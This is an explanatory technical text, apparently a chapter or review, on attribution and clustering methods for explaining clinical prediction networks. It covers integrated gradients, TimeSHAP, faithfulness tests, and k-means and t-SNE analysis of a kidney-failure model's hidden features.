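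Deep SHAP is faster because it uses the network's internal structure. It builds on DeepLIFT, a method that compares each hidden feature's value for the patient with its value for a reference input and passes the differences backwards, layer by layer. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes Deep SHAP as exact for linear models and some simple networks, but only a heuristic for more complex ones. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) points out a drawback of DeepLIFT, which is that it can give different attributions for two networks with the same output for every possible patient.

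Their own method, integrated gradients, avoids this. A gradient measures how fast the output changes as an input changes, and software can calculate it for all 1,200 inputs in one backward pass. The gradient at the patient's own values can mislead, though. Suppose a risk score rises with creatinine up to 4.0 mg/dl and is flat above that. A patient at 6.0 has a gradient of zero, although creatinine is the reason for the high score. Integrated gradients therefore follows a straight line from a reference record $x'$ to the patient's record $x$ and adds up the gradients along the way:

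$$\text{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Integrated gradients usually needs between 20 and 300 steps. Like SHAP values, its attributions add up to the difference between the patient's prediction and the reference prediction, but the two methods can divide that difference differently. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a score that equals the smaller of two inputs. If the reference values are both 0 and the patient's values are 1 and 3, the first input is smaller all along the line from the reference to the patient, so integrated gradients gives it the whole score of 1. Neither input raises the score on its own, so the Shapley value gives each 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

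GradientSHAP averages integrated gradients over many reference patients, sampling random points on the lines. Despite its name, its results can differ from SHAP values no matter how many samples it uses. In the last example, it would give 1 and 0.

### TimeSHAP, step by step

In a recurrent network, which carries hidden features forward from hour to hour, the latest hour gets all the credit if KernelSHAP varies only that hour's inputs. Bento, Saleiro and colleagues (2020) designed *TimeSHAP* to vary the whole sequence instead. Its reference record contains each measurement's average in the training data, repeated for every hour. For the record of 50 measurements over 24 hours, it would work like this:

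1. The algorithm splits the record into a recent part and an older part and treats them as two players, so four runs of the network give the older part's attribution. It starts with only the latest hour in the recent part and moves the split back an hour at a time. Once the older part's attribution falls below a chosen tolerance, it lumps all those older hours together.
2. To attribute by time, it switches whole hours on and off. If ten hours remain after pruning, they and the older block make 11 players and only 2,048 groups, so an exact calculation is possible.
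3. To attribute by input, it switches a measurement such as creatinine on or off for all 24 hours at once. Fifty measurements still form about 10^15 groups, so this step relies on KernelSHAP's sampling.
4. To attribute by cell, it takes the hours and measurements that scored above a threshold and treats each cell where they cross as a player. It groups the other cells of each such hour, and of each such measurement, and puts everything else into one group, apart from the pruned block. Three measurements and two hours give 13 players.

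The shortcuts can miss important inputs. If one old event raises the prediction by 0.10 and another lowers it by 0.09, the older part as a whole has an attribution of about 0.01, and the algorithm will prune both events. The last step also assumes that the important cells lie where important hours and important measurements intersect.

Bento and colleagues tested TimeSHAP on a network that detects bank fraud. Pruning cut the median sequence from about 139 events to 14. They also ran the method ten times on the same predictions to measure the effect of random sampling. The standard deviation of the event attributions was 1.71 times their mean without pruning and 0.98 times with it, so a single run can be far off. A looser pruning tolerance reduced this ratio to 0.68, but fewer events then received their own attributions.

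Much of the case for the explanations is that fraud analysts recognised the patterns, which is evidence of plausibility. The evidence for one finding went beyond plausibility. The client's age had a surprisingly high attribution, and a separate audit then found that the network raised more false alarms for older clients.

Researchers have since applied TimeSHAP in medicine, for example to explain the kidney model CT-Former. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Irregular Temporal Classification of Multidrug Resistance Acquisition* (2024) adapts it to neural networks for intensive care that make a new prediction at every time step, explaining each prediction from the patient's record up to that point.

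### Gaps, filled-in values and impossible histories

Hospital records rarely have a value for every hour. *Interpretable Adaptive Graph Fusion Network for Mortality and Complication Prediction in ICUs* (Cifci, Öney and colleagues, 2025) used American intensive-care data in which vital signs arrived several times an hour but laboratory results only about every eight hours. On an hourly grid, roughly seven out of eight creatinine cells would be empty. The study's software fills each gap with a weighted average of the previous value and the patient's mean. For example, if the previous value has a weight of 0.8, a creatinine of 2.0 mg/dl in a patient whose mean is 1.2 becomes 1.84 after one hour and 1.71 after two.

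An attribution for one of these cells credits a number that no laboratory reported and takes credit away from the real measurement. If SHAP replaces the 2.0 but keeps the 1.84 and the 1.71, those two values still indicate high creatinine, so the network's prediction may hardly change.

Many networks also take in a mask, which is 1 for a cell with a real measurement and 0 for a filled-in one. Masks help prediction for the same reason the test count does in the hypothetical ward model. If SHAP treats the value and its mask as separate features, it can create a record of a test that came back average. If it switches them together, one number combines credit for the result with credit for the decision to test, and developers will probably label that number "creatinine".

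Replacing single cells can produce histories that no patient could have. If a man's creatinine has been 3.0 for days, replacing one cell with the training average of 1.1 makes his record show a complete recovery followed by a rise of 1.9 within an hour, far more than KDIGO's definition of AKI requires. A network that has learned to associate rises with risk might then predict a higher risk than it did from the original record, which would make his high creatinine appear protective.

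Integrated gradients avoids such jumps if the reference record is flat, because it changes all cells together. But halfway between the reference and the real record, the patient has half a dose of every drug and a mask of 0.5. The choice of reference also matters, since a creatinine of 0 is impossible in raw units but may stand for a typical patient after rescaling. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) compared references on three sets of medical images. References based on counterfactuals (altered versions of the patient's own image) highlighted the relevant areas best.

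### What disappears in a sum over time

A chart with 1,200 attributions per patient is hard to read, so developers usually combine each measurement's hourly attributions into one number. Suppose a network's score is the last creatinine minus the first. A patient has 3.0 at both times, and the reference patients average 1.0 at both. The last value gets an attribution of +2.0 and the first gets −2.0. Their sum is 0, the same as for a measurement that the network ignores. Adding their absolute values gives 4.0, which makes creatinine look decisive even though the patient's score equals the reference average. Neither total shows that the network responds to a rise in creatinine.

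Averaging over the hours also hides when an input mattered. An attribution of 0.24 in a single hour and one of 0.01 in each of 24 hours both average 0.01 over the day, but a doctor would want to know about the single hour. TimeSHAP's attributions by input also omit the timing, because the method switches a measurement off for all hours at once.

An explanation that keeps the hours separate can still be hard to read. *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (2025) examined predictions of circulatory failure in five-minute steps. Attributions from some methods jumped abruptly while the patient's measurements changed smoothly, and a version of integrated gradients concentrated its attributions on one or two measurements. These are good reasons to suspect the attributions, but a network can itself respond abruptly to smooth changes, and then a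 faithful explanation would jump too.

### Tests of faithfulness

The most common test, comprehensiveness, replaces the inputs that have the highest attributions and measures how much the prediction changes. A second test, sufficiency, keeps only those inputs and checks whether the prediction stays about the same. A useful ranking should do better than a random one on both tests. This comparison can expose a method that gives high attributions to inputs the network ignores.

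But removing inputs creates the same impossible histories as SHAP does, so a large change in the prediction may only mean that the network was never trained on such a record. The test can also give a better score to a method that uses the same replacement values. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to mathematical properties partly because they could think of no empirical test that separated a bad attribution from a badly behaved network or a side effect of altering the data.

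Researchers can choose more realistic replacements. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) compared deleting a measurement, replacing it with the median from the training data, and replacing it with the patient's own value of the same measurement nearest in time. They prefer the last option, which keeps the record believable. But one creatinine result is often close to the next, so the swap may barely change the prediction even if the network depends heavily on creatinine.

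Another answer is to remove the top-ranked inputs from the training data and train a new network. If accuracy falls much more than it does after removing random inputs, the ranking found useful information. Sarpong and Commey consider this one of the more defensible tests because the new network is trained on the altered records. However, the new network may rely on different inputs from the one being explained. If the original relied on creatinine, a network trained without creatinine can learn to use eGFR instead and be just as accurate, so a correct attribution would fail the test.

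Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests that change the network instead of the patient's record. One replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, and the other trains a network on shuffled outcomes. An explanation that stays the same afterwards cannot depend on what the original network learned. According to Sarpong and Commey's review, integrated gradients passed both tests, while guided backpropagation, a method for highlighting parts of images, failed both. Inaccurate explanations can also pass. KernelSHAP uses only the network's outputs, so its attributions will nearly always change when the outputs do, even if they are wrong for the trained network.

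Developers can test an explanation method against something closer to a known answer by planting a shortcut in the training data. They could add a column that gives the outcome away, such as a dialysis code that staff entered after the outcome, and check whether the explanation ranks it first. They would also have to scramble the column and confirm that the predictions get worse, since the network may not have learned the shortcut. A method that misses an obvious shortcut has a serious fault, but a method that finds it may still miss a subtle one or divide credit badly among ordinary measurements.

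The easiest check is to explain the same prediction with several methods. Krishna and colleagues did this with six methods on four tasks. Sarpong and Commey report that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Methods can disagree without any of them being faulty, because they may compare the patient with different references or divide credit by different rules, as in the example of the smaller of two inputs. But when they disagree, a reader can't treat any one ranking as definitive. Agreement is also weak evidence of faithfulness when the methods share a reference record and the same impossible histories.

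Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models*, found that explanations can agree on the most important input but rarely on the next ones. They used data from Australian hospitals to predict which ward patients would deteriorate within eight hours. The explanations agreed on the top input for 84% of patients, the top two for 20% and the top three for under 3%. For predictions of children's readmission to hospital, the figures were 55% for the top input and under 1% for the top two. Some of the disagreement may reflect real differences between models, since the comparison included both boosted trees and a neural network.

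### Results on hospital data

The larger benchmarks use general hospital data, mostly from intensive care, and do not test kidney models specifically. In November 2026 Yeo and colleagues published tests of five networks that predict death, readmission and long stays from roughly the first 48 hours of intensive-care records. They measured faithfulness by replacing growing shares of the top-ranked measurements and averaging the change in the prediction. TimeSHAP scored between 0.009 and 0.029, not far above random rankings at 0.002 to 0.007, while integrated gradients scored between 0.031 and 0.067.

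They also measured plausibility, by checking whether the top-ranked cells were ones that a standard score of organ failure counts as severe. On a network called STraTS, the results were:

| Method | Faithfulness | Plausibility (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| TSR (rescales gradients by time and by input) | 0.071 | 0.595 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.067 | 0.577 |
| WinIT (removes inputs over windows of time) | 0.032 | 0.621 |
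| TimeSHAP | 0.029 | 0.513 |
| Yeo and colleagues' own method | 0.016 | 0.536 |
| Random | 0.007 | 0.502 |

WinIT gave the most plausible explanations but was less than half as faithful as TSR or integrated gradients. A doctor choosing the method whose explanations made the most medical sense would have picked WinIT. This result comes from one network and one measure of each property, but it is direct evidence that the most plausible method on clinical data is not always the most faithful.

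Yeo and colleagues had an interest in the benchmark's results because they were introducing a competing method, which looks for recurring patterns in a network's hidden features. Their method was the most faithful on the other four networks. The test may also put TimeSHAP at a disadvantage, because the task is to rank all the cells and TimeSHAP singles out a few and groups the rest.

An earlier benchmark gave similar results for SHAP. In *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of network on three tasks and scored each method by combining comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Integrated gradients beat KernelSHAP in seven of the nine cases. KernelSHAP beat random rankings in all nine, so it captured something about the networks. DeepLIFT lost to random rankings in three cases, all with networks that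 have attention layers, which learn how much weight to give each part of a record. Deep SHAP uses DeepLIFT's rules, so this is a reason for caution about using it on such networks. On the networks with attention layers, a method that combines attention weights with gradients beat integrated gradients in four of six cases and ran about 15 times faster.

Fan and colleagues call KernelSHAP computationally infeasible for this kind of model because explaining all 137,778 patients in one dataset would take an estimated 300 hours. That is about eight seconds per patient, so the objection applies much less to explaining one prediction at the bedside than to studying a whole population. They tested faithfulness on about 1,000 patients per task.

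Brankovic and colleagues took patients whose deterioration the model had predicted correctly and compared the explanation's top-ranked input with the vital sign that later set off the hospital's alarm. The two matched in 48% of cases for SHAP on boosted trees, 69% for SHAP on a neural network, and 73% for deep Taylor decomposition, another method for neural networks. When they excluded cases where an administrative input such as length of stay ranked first, the match rose to between 75% and 80%.

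These figures measure how often the explanation points to the coming problem, which is useful to a doctor, but they provide little evidence about faithfulness. Length of stay ranked first for more than a third of the boosted-tree predictions, and the model may have relied on it. If it did, the explanation was right about the model, and leaving out length of stay made the results look better by dropping the cases where the model's calculation differed from a doctor's reasoning.

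### A repeatable ranking in intensive care

Cifci and colleagues checked the stability of their explanations, which readers could easily mistake for a test of faithfulness. Their network links each intensive-care patient to others with similar records and predicts six outcomes, including death and AKI. For AKI it reached an AUROC of 0.91. They explained the network with GradientSHAP and averaged the attributions over time. They repeated the calculation with five random seeds and with either 50 or 100 reference patients. Global importance rankings correlated at 0.94 to 0.97, and they conclude that the explanations are not sensitive to random initialisation or choice of background data.

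The result shows that chance in the sampling hardly affects the overall ranking, which is useful to know because TimeSHAP's attributions varied so much between runs on the fraud data. But the attributions for one patient can still vary when global importance is steady. Using 100 reference patients instead of 50 also doesn't test the effect of where they come from, such as the general population or a kidney clinic, which can matter a great deal.

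An explanation method can be repeatable without reflecting how the network works. A program that listed the inputs in alphabetical order would get a perfect repeatability score of 1.0. Systematic errors also repeat. If unrealistic records inflate creatinine's attribution, they will do so with every random seed.

Cifci and colleagues report no removal or randomisation test. Their abstract names lactate, creatinine and drugs that raise blood pressure as the dominant influences on the network's predictions, but their results put age first, followed by the trends in sodium and creatinine. They describe both lists as fitting clinical knowledge.

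They had nearly everything they needed for a planted-shortcut test. To check their safeguards against leakage (information about the outcome that would not exist yet in real use), they trained a second version of the network on data that included measurements from after the outcome. Its AUROC rose above 0.98, so the network was almost certainly using those measurements. A faithful explanation should have ranked some of the later measurements near the top, but they report no attributions for this version.

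## Clustering a model's internal features: the KFDeep kidney failure model

Attribution methods estimate how much each input contributes to a network's prediction. Some developers also examine the hidden features the network computes between input and output, by grouping patients whose hidden features are similar and checking whether the groups make medical sense. The developers of KFDeep, a deep learning model that predicts kidney failure in people with CKD, did both and report that the results agree with medical knowledge.

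### A prediction from the whole record

KFDeep uses the same eight inputs as the full Kidney Failure Risk Equation: age, sex, eGFR, uACR, and the blood levels of calcium, phosphate, bicarbonate and albumin. The equation needs only one set of these measurements, while KFDeep takes them from every visit and updates its prediction when new results arrive. Suppose two men of the same age both have an eGFR of 40 today, but one has been at 40 for five years and the other was at 60 two years ago. If their other current measurements match, the equation gives them the same risk, but a network given their histories can give the second man a higher risk.

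The network is a time-aware LSTM. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) is a recurrent network that carries a list of numbers, called its memory, from visit to visit. At each visit it calculates how much of the old memory to keep and how much new information to add. An ordinary LSTM treats all visits as evenly spaced, which suits hourly hospital data better than clinic visits that may be three months or two years apart. The usual time-aware design splits the memory into a short-term part and a remainder, and shrinks the short-term part more when the gap between visits is longer. A common choice is to multiply the short-term part by $1/\ln(e+\Delta t)$, where $\Delta t$ is the gap. With the gap in months, 57% of the short-term part remains after three months and 30% after two years.

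The developers built KFDeep with the records of 4,587 patients and tested it on three external cohorts with repeated measurements. Its AUROC was 0.931 internally and 0.814, 0.843 and 0.936 in the external cohorts. Part of the spread may come from differences between the cohorts, since patients are easier to rank when some have very mild disease and others very severe disease than when all are moderately ill. Three external cohorts are more than most kidney models are tested on, and these results are the best evidence that KFDeep works, independent of any explanation of the model.

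The SHAP analysis ranked uACR and eGFR highest. Nephrologists would agree, but all eight inputs were already known to predict kidney failure, so almost any ranking would have looked plausible. The ranking also doesn't show whether KFDeep uses a patient's history, which is the reason for having a time-aware network. A network that used only the latest visit could rank the same two inputs highest. One way to test this is to cut each patient's record down to the last visit and measure how much the predictions change.

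### From hidden features to three clusters

The cluster analysis has four steps:

1. Run the trained network on every patient and save the hidden features. Each patient becomes a point in a space with one dimension per feature.
2. Sort the points into clusters with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm.
3. Draw the points on a flat map with another algorithm, t-SNE, and colour them by cluster.
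4. Compare the patients' medical measurements between clusters.

K-means looks for the grouping that makes this sum as small as possible:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i\in C_k}\lVert h_i-m_k\rVert^2$$

Here $h_i$ is the list of hidden features of patient $i$, $C_k$ is cluster number $k$, and $m_k$ is the cluster's centre, the average of its members. *Selective inference for k-means clustering* (Chen and Witten, 2022) describes the usual procedure. The software picks $K$ of the points at random as starting centres and assigns every point to the nearest one. It then recalculates each centre as the average of its cluster, reassigns the points, and repeats these two steps until no point changes cluster. These steps can't improve the final grouping any further, but a different random start may lead to a better one. The researcher chooses $K$, and the software returns that many clusters whether or not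 the data contain distinct groups.

KFDeep's developers report three clusters. Patients in CKD stages 4 and 5 (eGFR below 30) made up 2.1% of the first, 7.8% of the second and 25.5% of the third. The association between cluster and stage had a Cramér's V of 0.223.

Cramér's V measures how closely two sets of categories go together, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly):

$$V=\sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{n\,\min(r-1,\;c-1)}}$$

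In this formula $n$ is the number of patients, $r$ the number of clusters and $c$ the number of stages. $\chi^2$ is calculated from the actual number of patients in each combination of cluster and stage and the number expected if the two were unrelated. The difference is squared and divided by the expected number, and the results are added up. For example, if three clusters of 100 patients have 2, 8 and 25 patients in the late stages, the expected numbers in each cluster are about 11.7 late-stage patients and 88.3 others. This gives a $\chi^2$ of 27.6, and V is the square root of 27.6/300, or 0.30. V also depends on the sizes of the clusters and on how finely the stages are divided, so 0.30 and 0.223 aren't directly comparable.

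By the usual rules of thumb, a Cramér's V of 0.223 is a weak to moderate association between cluster and CKD stage. Even in the third cluster, about three-quarters of the patients were not in stage 4 or 5, so the clusters do not reproduce the CKD stages. This is not a fault in the model, because a network that merely copied the stage would be useless, and someone with an eGFR of 60 who is losing a lot of albumin may be at higher risk than someone with a stable eGFR of 28. A small p-value would add little, because with 4,587 patients, three clusters and five stages, even a V of 0.05 would be statistically significant.

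The developers caution that their analyses are observational and should not be read causally. If phosphate is higher in the third cluster, for instance, it doesn't follow that lowering a patient's phosphate would protect the kidneys. They are right about effects in patients, but there is a separate problem with using the clusters as evidence about the network. The way it was trained makes it hard to tell whether the clusters show that it has learned something about kidney disease.

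### Why a severity gradient was likely anyway

Training changes the hidden features until the last layer can turn them into accurate predictions of kidney failure. In a typical network the last layer multiplies the features by weights $w$ and adds them up, which gives the log-odds $z$ of the outcome. For any two patients, therefore,

$$|z_1-z_2|=|w\cdot(h_1-h_2)|\le\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert h_1-h_2\rVert$$

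so patients with very different predicted risks have to be far apart in the space of hidden features. If the length of $w$ is 2, a patient with a risk of 1% (log-odds of −4.6) and one with a risk of 50% (log-odds of 0) are at least 2.3 apart. K-means groups points that are close together, so it will tend to put these two in different clusters.

The inequality doesn't guarantee this. It applies to the features that feed directly into the last layer, and those features may vary even more in directions that don't affect the predicted risk. K-means could then sort the patients by something else. Still, one should expect a gradient of risk across the clusters from any network that predicts kidney failure well. Since low eGFR is one of the strongest predictors of kidney failure, a gradient of risk will nearly always come with a gradient of CKD stage.

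In this invented example, nine CKD patients get a risk score with one point for every 10 units of eGFR below 90 and two points for every tenfold increase in uACR above 30 mg/g. K-means then sorts them into three clusters by score alone. The last two columns show the results of two runs with different starting centres.

| Patient | eGFR | uACR | Category | Score | Cluster (start at A, D, I) | Cluster (start at A, H, I) |
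|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 30 | G2 | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 70 | 30 | G2 | 2.0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 60 | 30 | G2 | 3.0 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 70 | 300 | G2 | 4.0 | 2 | 1 |
| E | 50 | 300 | G3a | 6.0 | 2 | 2 |
| F | 28 | 30 | G4 | 6.2 | 2 | 2 |
| G | 60 | 3,000 | G2 | 7.0 | 2 | 2 |
| H | 25 | 300 | G4 | 8.5 | 3 | 2 |
| I | 20 | 3,000 | G4 | 11.0 | 3 | 3 |

In the first run, the share of patients in G4 rises across the three clusters from none of three to one of four to two of two, and the average eGFR falls from 70 to 52 to 22.5. The second run puts D and H in different clusters, but the share still rises, from none of four to two of four to one of one. The score is a two-line formula and the clusters are just its low, middle and high values, so they are not evidence that it discovered three kinds of kidney disease or understands nephrology.

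Measurements outside the score would probably follow the same pattern, because phosphate tends to rise, bicarbonate tends to fall and anaemia becomes more common as kidney function declines. If a table compared the three clusters on ten such measurements, most of the differences would reflect the single fact that some patients have worse kidneys than others, even though they could look like ten separate confirmations.

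A severity gradient rules out some gross errors, but KFDeep's AUROC had already made those very unlikely. For example, if the third cluster had contained the healthiest patients by every measure except predicted risk, the developers might have found a reversed label or a table with its rows out of order.

### Clusters in data that have none

The concern about three clusters applies beyond KFDeep. Chen and Witten simulated 100 points with two measurements each, drawn from a single bell-shaped cloud without any groups, and used k-means to divide them into three clusters. The method inevitably produced clusters with clearly different averages. The researchers repeated this on 2,000 simulated datasets, using a standard test to compare two of the clusters. The p-values were far too small, so the test repeatedly reported significant differences even though the data contained no real groups.

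Using the same data to form groups and then compare them is commonly called double dipping. *Post-clustering difference testing* (2022) warns that significant differences found this way may be an artifact of the clustering. KFDeep computes its hidden features from inputs that include eGFR and uACR, and those features determine the clusters. Comparing eGFR between the clusters therefore reuses information that helped form them.

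Holding back some of the patients does not solve the problem. Chen and Witten clustered half the data and assigned each point in the other half to the cluster of its nearest neighbours. The test on the second half was still badly wrong, because those points' own measurements had determined which clusters they joined. Chen and Witten instead account for the clustering by calculating how often data without a true difference would produce a gap this large, counting only datasets on which k-means would have gone through exactly the same steps. Their method assumes normally distributed data with a known variance, so it would need some adapting before use on a network's hidden features.

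The differences between KFDeep's clusters are real. Patients in the third cluster, for example, were more often in stages 4 and 5. But the comparison can't establish that the patients fall into three separate types. They might equally well lie along one continuous range that k-means has cut in two places, just as dividing a school class into thirds by height would produce groups that differ in height.

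### How t-SNE draws its map

A map with three coloured patches makes separate types look more convincing. t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) produces such maps by trying to keep neighbours together. It starts by converting distances between patients into similarities. The similarity of patient $j$ to patient $i$ is

$$p_{j|i}=\frac{\exp(-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\ne i}\exp(-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2)}$$

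where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between their hidden features. The software sets the width $\sigma_i$ separately for each patient, so that everyone has roughly the same effective number of neighbours, a setting called the perplexity. It then averages the similarities in the two directions. On the map, the similarity of two points is proportional to $1/(1+\text{distance}^2)$, and the algorithm moves the points around until the two sets of similarities match as well as it can make them.

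The adjustable width is one reason why the size of a patch means little. Patients in a widely scattered group get a large $\sigma_i$, and those in a tight group get a small one. If two groups lie far apart and have the same shape and number of patients, but one is ten times as spread out, the similarities inside them are the same and t-SNE tends to draw them equally large. Long distances are unreliable because the measure of mismatch heavily penalises placing close neighbours far apart, but pairs of patients who were never neighbours contribute almost nothing to it, so the distance between them is only weakly constrained. *Cluster and then Embed* (2025) also warns that the relative positions and sizes of clusters on such maps need not reflect the original data. The distance between KFDeep's first and third clusters on the map therefore does not measure how differently the network treats them.

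The gaps between patches can mislead too. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, start from the fact that adding the same constant to every squared distance doesn't change the map. It multiplies the top and bottom of the formula's fraction by the same factor, which cancels. Suppose patients in the same cluster are 1 apart and patients in different clusters are 3 apart. Adding 1,000 to the squared distances, 1 and 9, makes the distances about 31.64 and 31.76. Everyone is then almost equally far from everyone else, yet t-SNE can draw the same map.

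From this they prove that even a perfectly clustered map can come from data with arbitrarily little separation between clusters. They also used measurements of 2,638 blood cells to build an artificial dataset whose clusters were barely separated but whose map was almost impossible to tell from the real one. When they changed the squared distances between 200 equally distant points by about 1% or less, t-SNE produced strikingly different maps depending on the changes.

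These proofs allow the data to have almost as many dimensions as points. A clinical network with thousands of patients usually has far fewer hidden features than patients, so KFDeep's map may be less exposed to the extreme cases. Earlier work has also proved that t-SNE shows clusters when the data contain round, well-separated ones. Three clear clusters on a map are therefore compatible with three real groups, but a reader can't tell from the map how separate those groups are.

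K-means gives each cluster one connected region of the feature space, and t-SNE keeps neighbours together, so the cluster colours will tend to form separate patches on the plot even if the patients vary continuously, with no gaps between groups. The patches are therefore not independent evidence that distinct groups exist.

The more worrying failure for safety may be that t-SNE hides unusual patients. Bergam and colleagues prove that no finished t-SNE map can show a point as an extreme outlier, however extreme it is in the data. They also mapped 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent. t-SNE mixed the fraudulent records with the rest, while principal component analysis, a simpler method that projects the data onto the directions in which they vary most, kept most of them apart. If a few patients with a rare kidney disease had very unusual hidden features in KFDeep, a t-SNE map could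 easily place them among the ordinary cases.

De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) make a good case for such maps in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*. They compare them to microscopes, which can reveal something that nobody thought to look for. Maps of this kind have exposed mislabelled samples, duplicates and differences caused only by how a laboratory processed its batches. They point out that clustering attracts less criticism than maps do, although it arguably distorts data more by forcing everything into separate groups. In their view, a map suggests hypotheses that researchers then have to test by other means. KFDeep's developers could colour their map by hospital or laboratory instead of by cluster. If the patches matched the laboratories, the developers would learn something important about their model that a severity gradient could not show.

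### Comparisons that would say more

The study reports no baseline for the 0.223. KFDeep's developers could run k-means directly on the patients' latest values of the eight inputs, rescaled so that uACR doesn't dominate merely because its numbers are large. They could also sort the patients by predicted risk and cut the list into three groups of the same sizes as the clusters. If either grouping were about as closely associated with CKD stage as the clusters of hidden features are, the gradient would be no evidence of anything special inside the network.

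The paper also doesn't report results for other random seeds or other numbers of clusters. The seed affects both the training of the network and the starting centres of k-means. The adjusted Rand index is a common measure of agreement between two groupings. It is 1 if they are identical and about 0 if they agree no more than expected by chance. If retraining with different seeds kept producing the same three clusters, with a high index, they would be a stable feature of the method and the data. They could still be slices of a continuous range, since a stable method will cut a range in the same places every time. Trying two, four or six clusters would help test this. If the severity gradient simply became coarser or finer, there would be no reason to think that three was special.

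Another useful control would be an untrained network. Even with random weights, hidden features contain some information about the inputs, so patients with similar eGFR and uACR may still end up close together. If clusters from random features showed much the same gradient, training would explain little of it. The developers could also compare the number and spacing of visits between clusters. Sicker patients tend to see their doctors more often, and a time-aware network uses the gaps between visits in its calculations, so some of the clustering may reflect the timing of visits.

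The most informative comparison would be among patients with nearly the same predicted risk. Suppose that, among patients with a risk of about 10%, one cluster mostly contained people whose eGFR was falling fast, and another contained people with a stable eGFR who were losing a lot of albumin. The hidden features would then separate patients who have the same risk for different reasons. Neither the predicted risk nor the CKD stage could do this, and the developers could check whether the distinction reappears in their three external cohorts. The distinction might still play no part in the predictions, because hidden features can contain information that the last layer does not use. To find out, the developers would have to change the features that separate the two groups and see whether the predicted risk changes.

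## Clustering patients by their SHAP values

Hidden features have no names, so a doctor who found two KFDeep clusters with the same predicted risk could not tell from them why the clusters differ. SHAP values avoid this problem because each one belongs to a named input. Developers can put the values in a table with one row per patient and one column per input, then run a clustering algorithm on the rows. If two clusters have similar predictions but their largest SHAP values are in different columns, the model relied on different inputs for each cluster.

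### What changes when the rows hold attributions

Clustering by SHAP values is as old as SHAP. *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (2017) calls it "supervised clustering" because the outcome shapes the clusters through the trained model. Clustering raw measurements requires deciding how much a unit of eGFR should count relative to a unit of uACR. SHAP values don't require this decision because they all have the units of the model's output. And a measurement that varies a lot between patients affects the clusters only if it affects the predictions.

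Suppose a kidney failure model has an average prediction of 0.10, and its inputs include height, which it ignores.

| Patient | eGFR | uACR | Height (cm) | SHAP, eGFR | SHAP, uACR | SHAP, height | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 20 | 190 | +0.20 | −0.02 | 0 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 28 | 40 | 155 | +0.18 | −0.01 | 0 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 75 | 2,500 | 188 | −0.03 | +0.21 | 0 | 0.28 |

Researchers who cluster raw values usually divide each measurement by its standard deviation first. If the standard deviations are 20 for eGFR, 1,000 for uACR and 10 for height, Patient 1 is 3.5 units from both of the others, because the difference in height from Patient 2 counts as much as the combined differences in eGFR and uACR from Patient 3. In SHAP values, Patient 1 is 0.02 from Patient 2 and 0.33 from Patient 3, because height's SHAP values are all zero and no longer affect the distances.

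In practice, a model may slightly use an irrelevant input. *Uncovering Clinical Risk Factors and Predicting Severe COVID-19 Cases Using UK Biobank* points out that the SHAP values of such an input vary little, so it hardly influences the clusters. Conditional SHAP is an exception because it can assign nonzero values to inputs the model never uses.

Clustering can also separate similar patients when the model's inputs overlap. If the model relies on creatinine for some patients and on eGFR for others, the algorithm may put them in different clusters even though both groups have the same underlying problem, poor filtration.

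The clusters may also reflect only levels of risk, because patients with very different predictions must have different rows of SHAP values. In *ExplaineR*, Zargari Marandi (2024) describes software that runs k-means on SHAP values, and expects three clusters to contain patients at high risk, those at low risk and those with uncertain predictions. These clusters would follow the same severity gradient as in KFDeep. Clusters can be evidence of different routes only if their predictions are similar.

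*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) reports an early test of how well the clusters account for the model's output. On census data, clusters of SHAP values did better than clusters from an older attribution method. This is a reason to prefer SHAP to the older method, but the test did not measure whether people fall into distinct types.

### A simulation with two known routes

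Lin and Fukuyama (2025), in *SHAP-Based Supervised Clustering for Sample Classification and the Generalized Waterfall Plot*, tested the method on data whose structure they knew. They generated 1,500 artificial cases with ten inputs, each spread evenly between −5 and 5, so the inputs themselves formed no groups. Two scores decided which of three classes a case was likely to belong to:

$$f_1=4x_1x_2+4x_1+4x_2+\dots,\qquad f_2=4x_1x_2-4x_1-4x_2+\dots$$

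The dots stand for the much weaker effects of the other eight inputs. When $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both positive, $f_1$ is high and the case usually belongs to class 1. When both are negative, $f_2$ is high and the case usually belongs to class 2. When their signs differ, the product makes both scores low in most cases, which leads to class 3. Class 3 therefore includes cases with a positive $x_1$ and a negative $x_2$, and cases with a negative $x_1$ and a positive $x_2$.

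Lin and Fukuyama trained boosted trees, which classified 90% of new cases correctly. They calculated each case's SHAP values from models that had not trained on that case, so that the explanations would not reflect memorised noise. The SHAP values formed four clusters, one for class 1, one for class 2 and one for each route to class 3, while a map of the raw inputs showed no clusters.

So the method can find separate routes when they exist and the model has learned them. This was an easy case, though, with two dominant inputs and sharply different routes. Lin and Fukuyama also found that a finer clustering, which split the class 1 cluster in two according to one of the weak inputs, fitted the data. They present this as a sign that SHAP values are stable, since the four main groups remained visible, but it also means that the right number of clusters was debatable even in this easy case.

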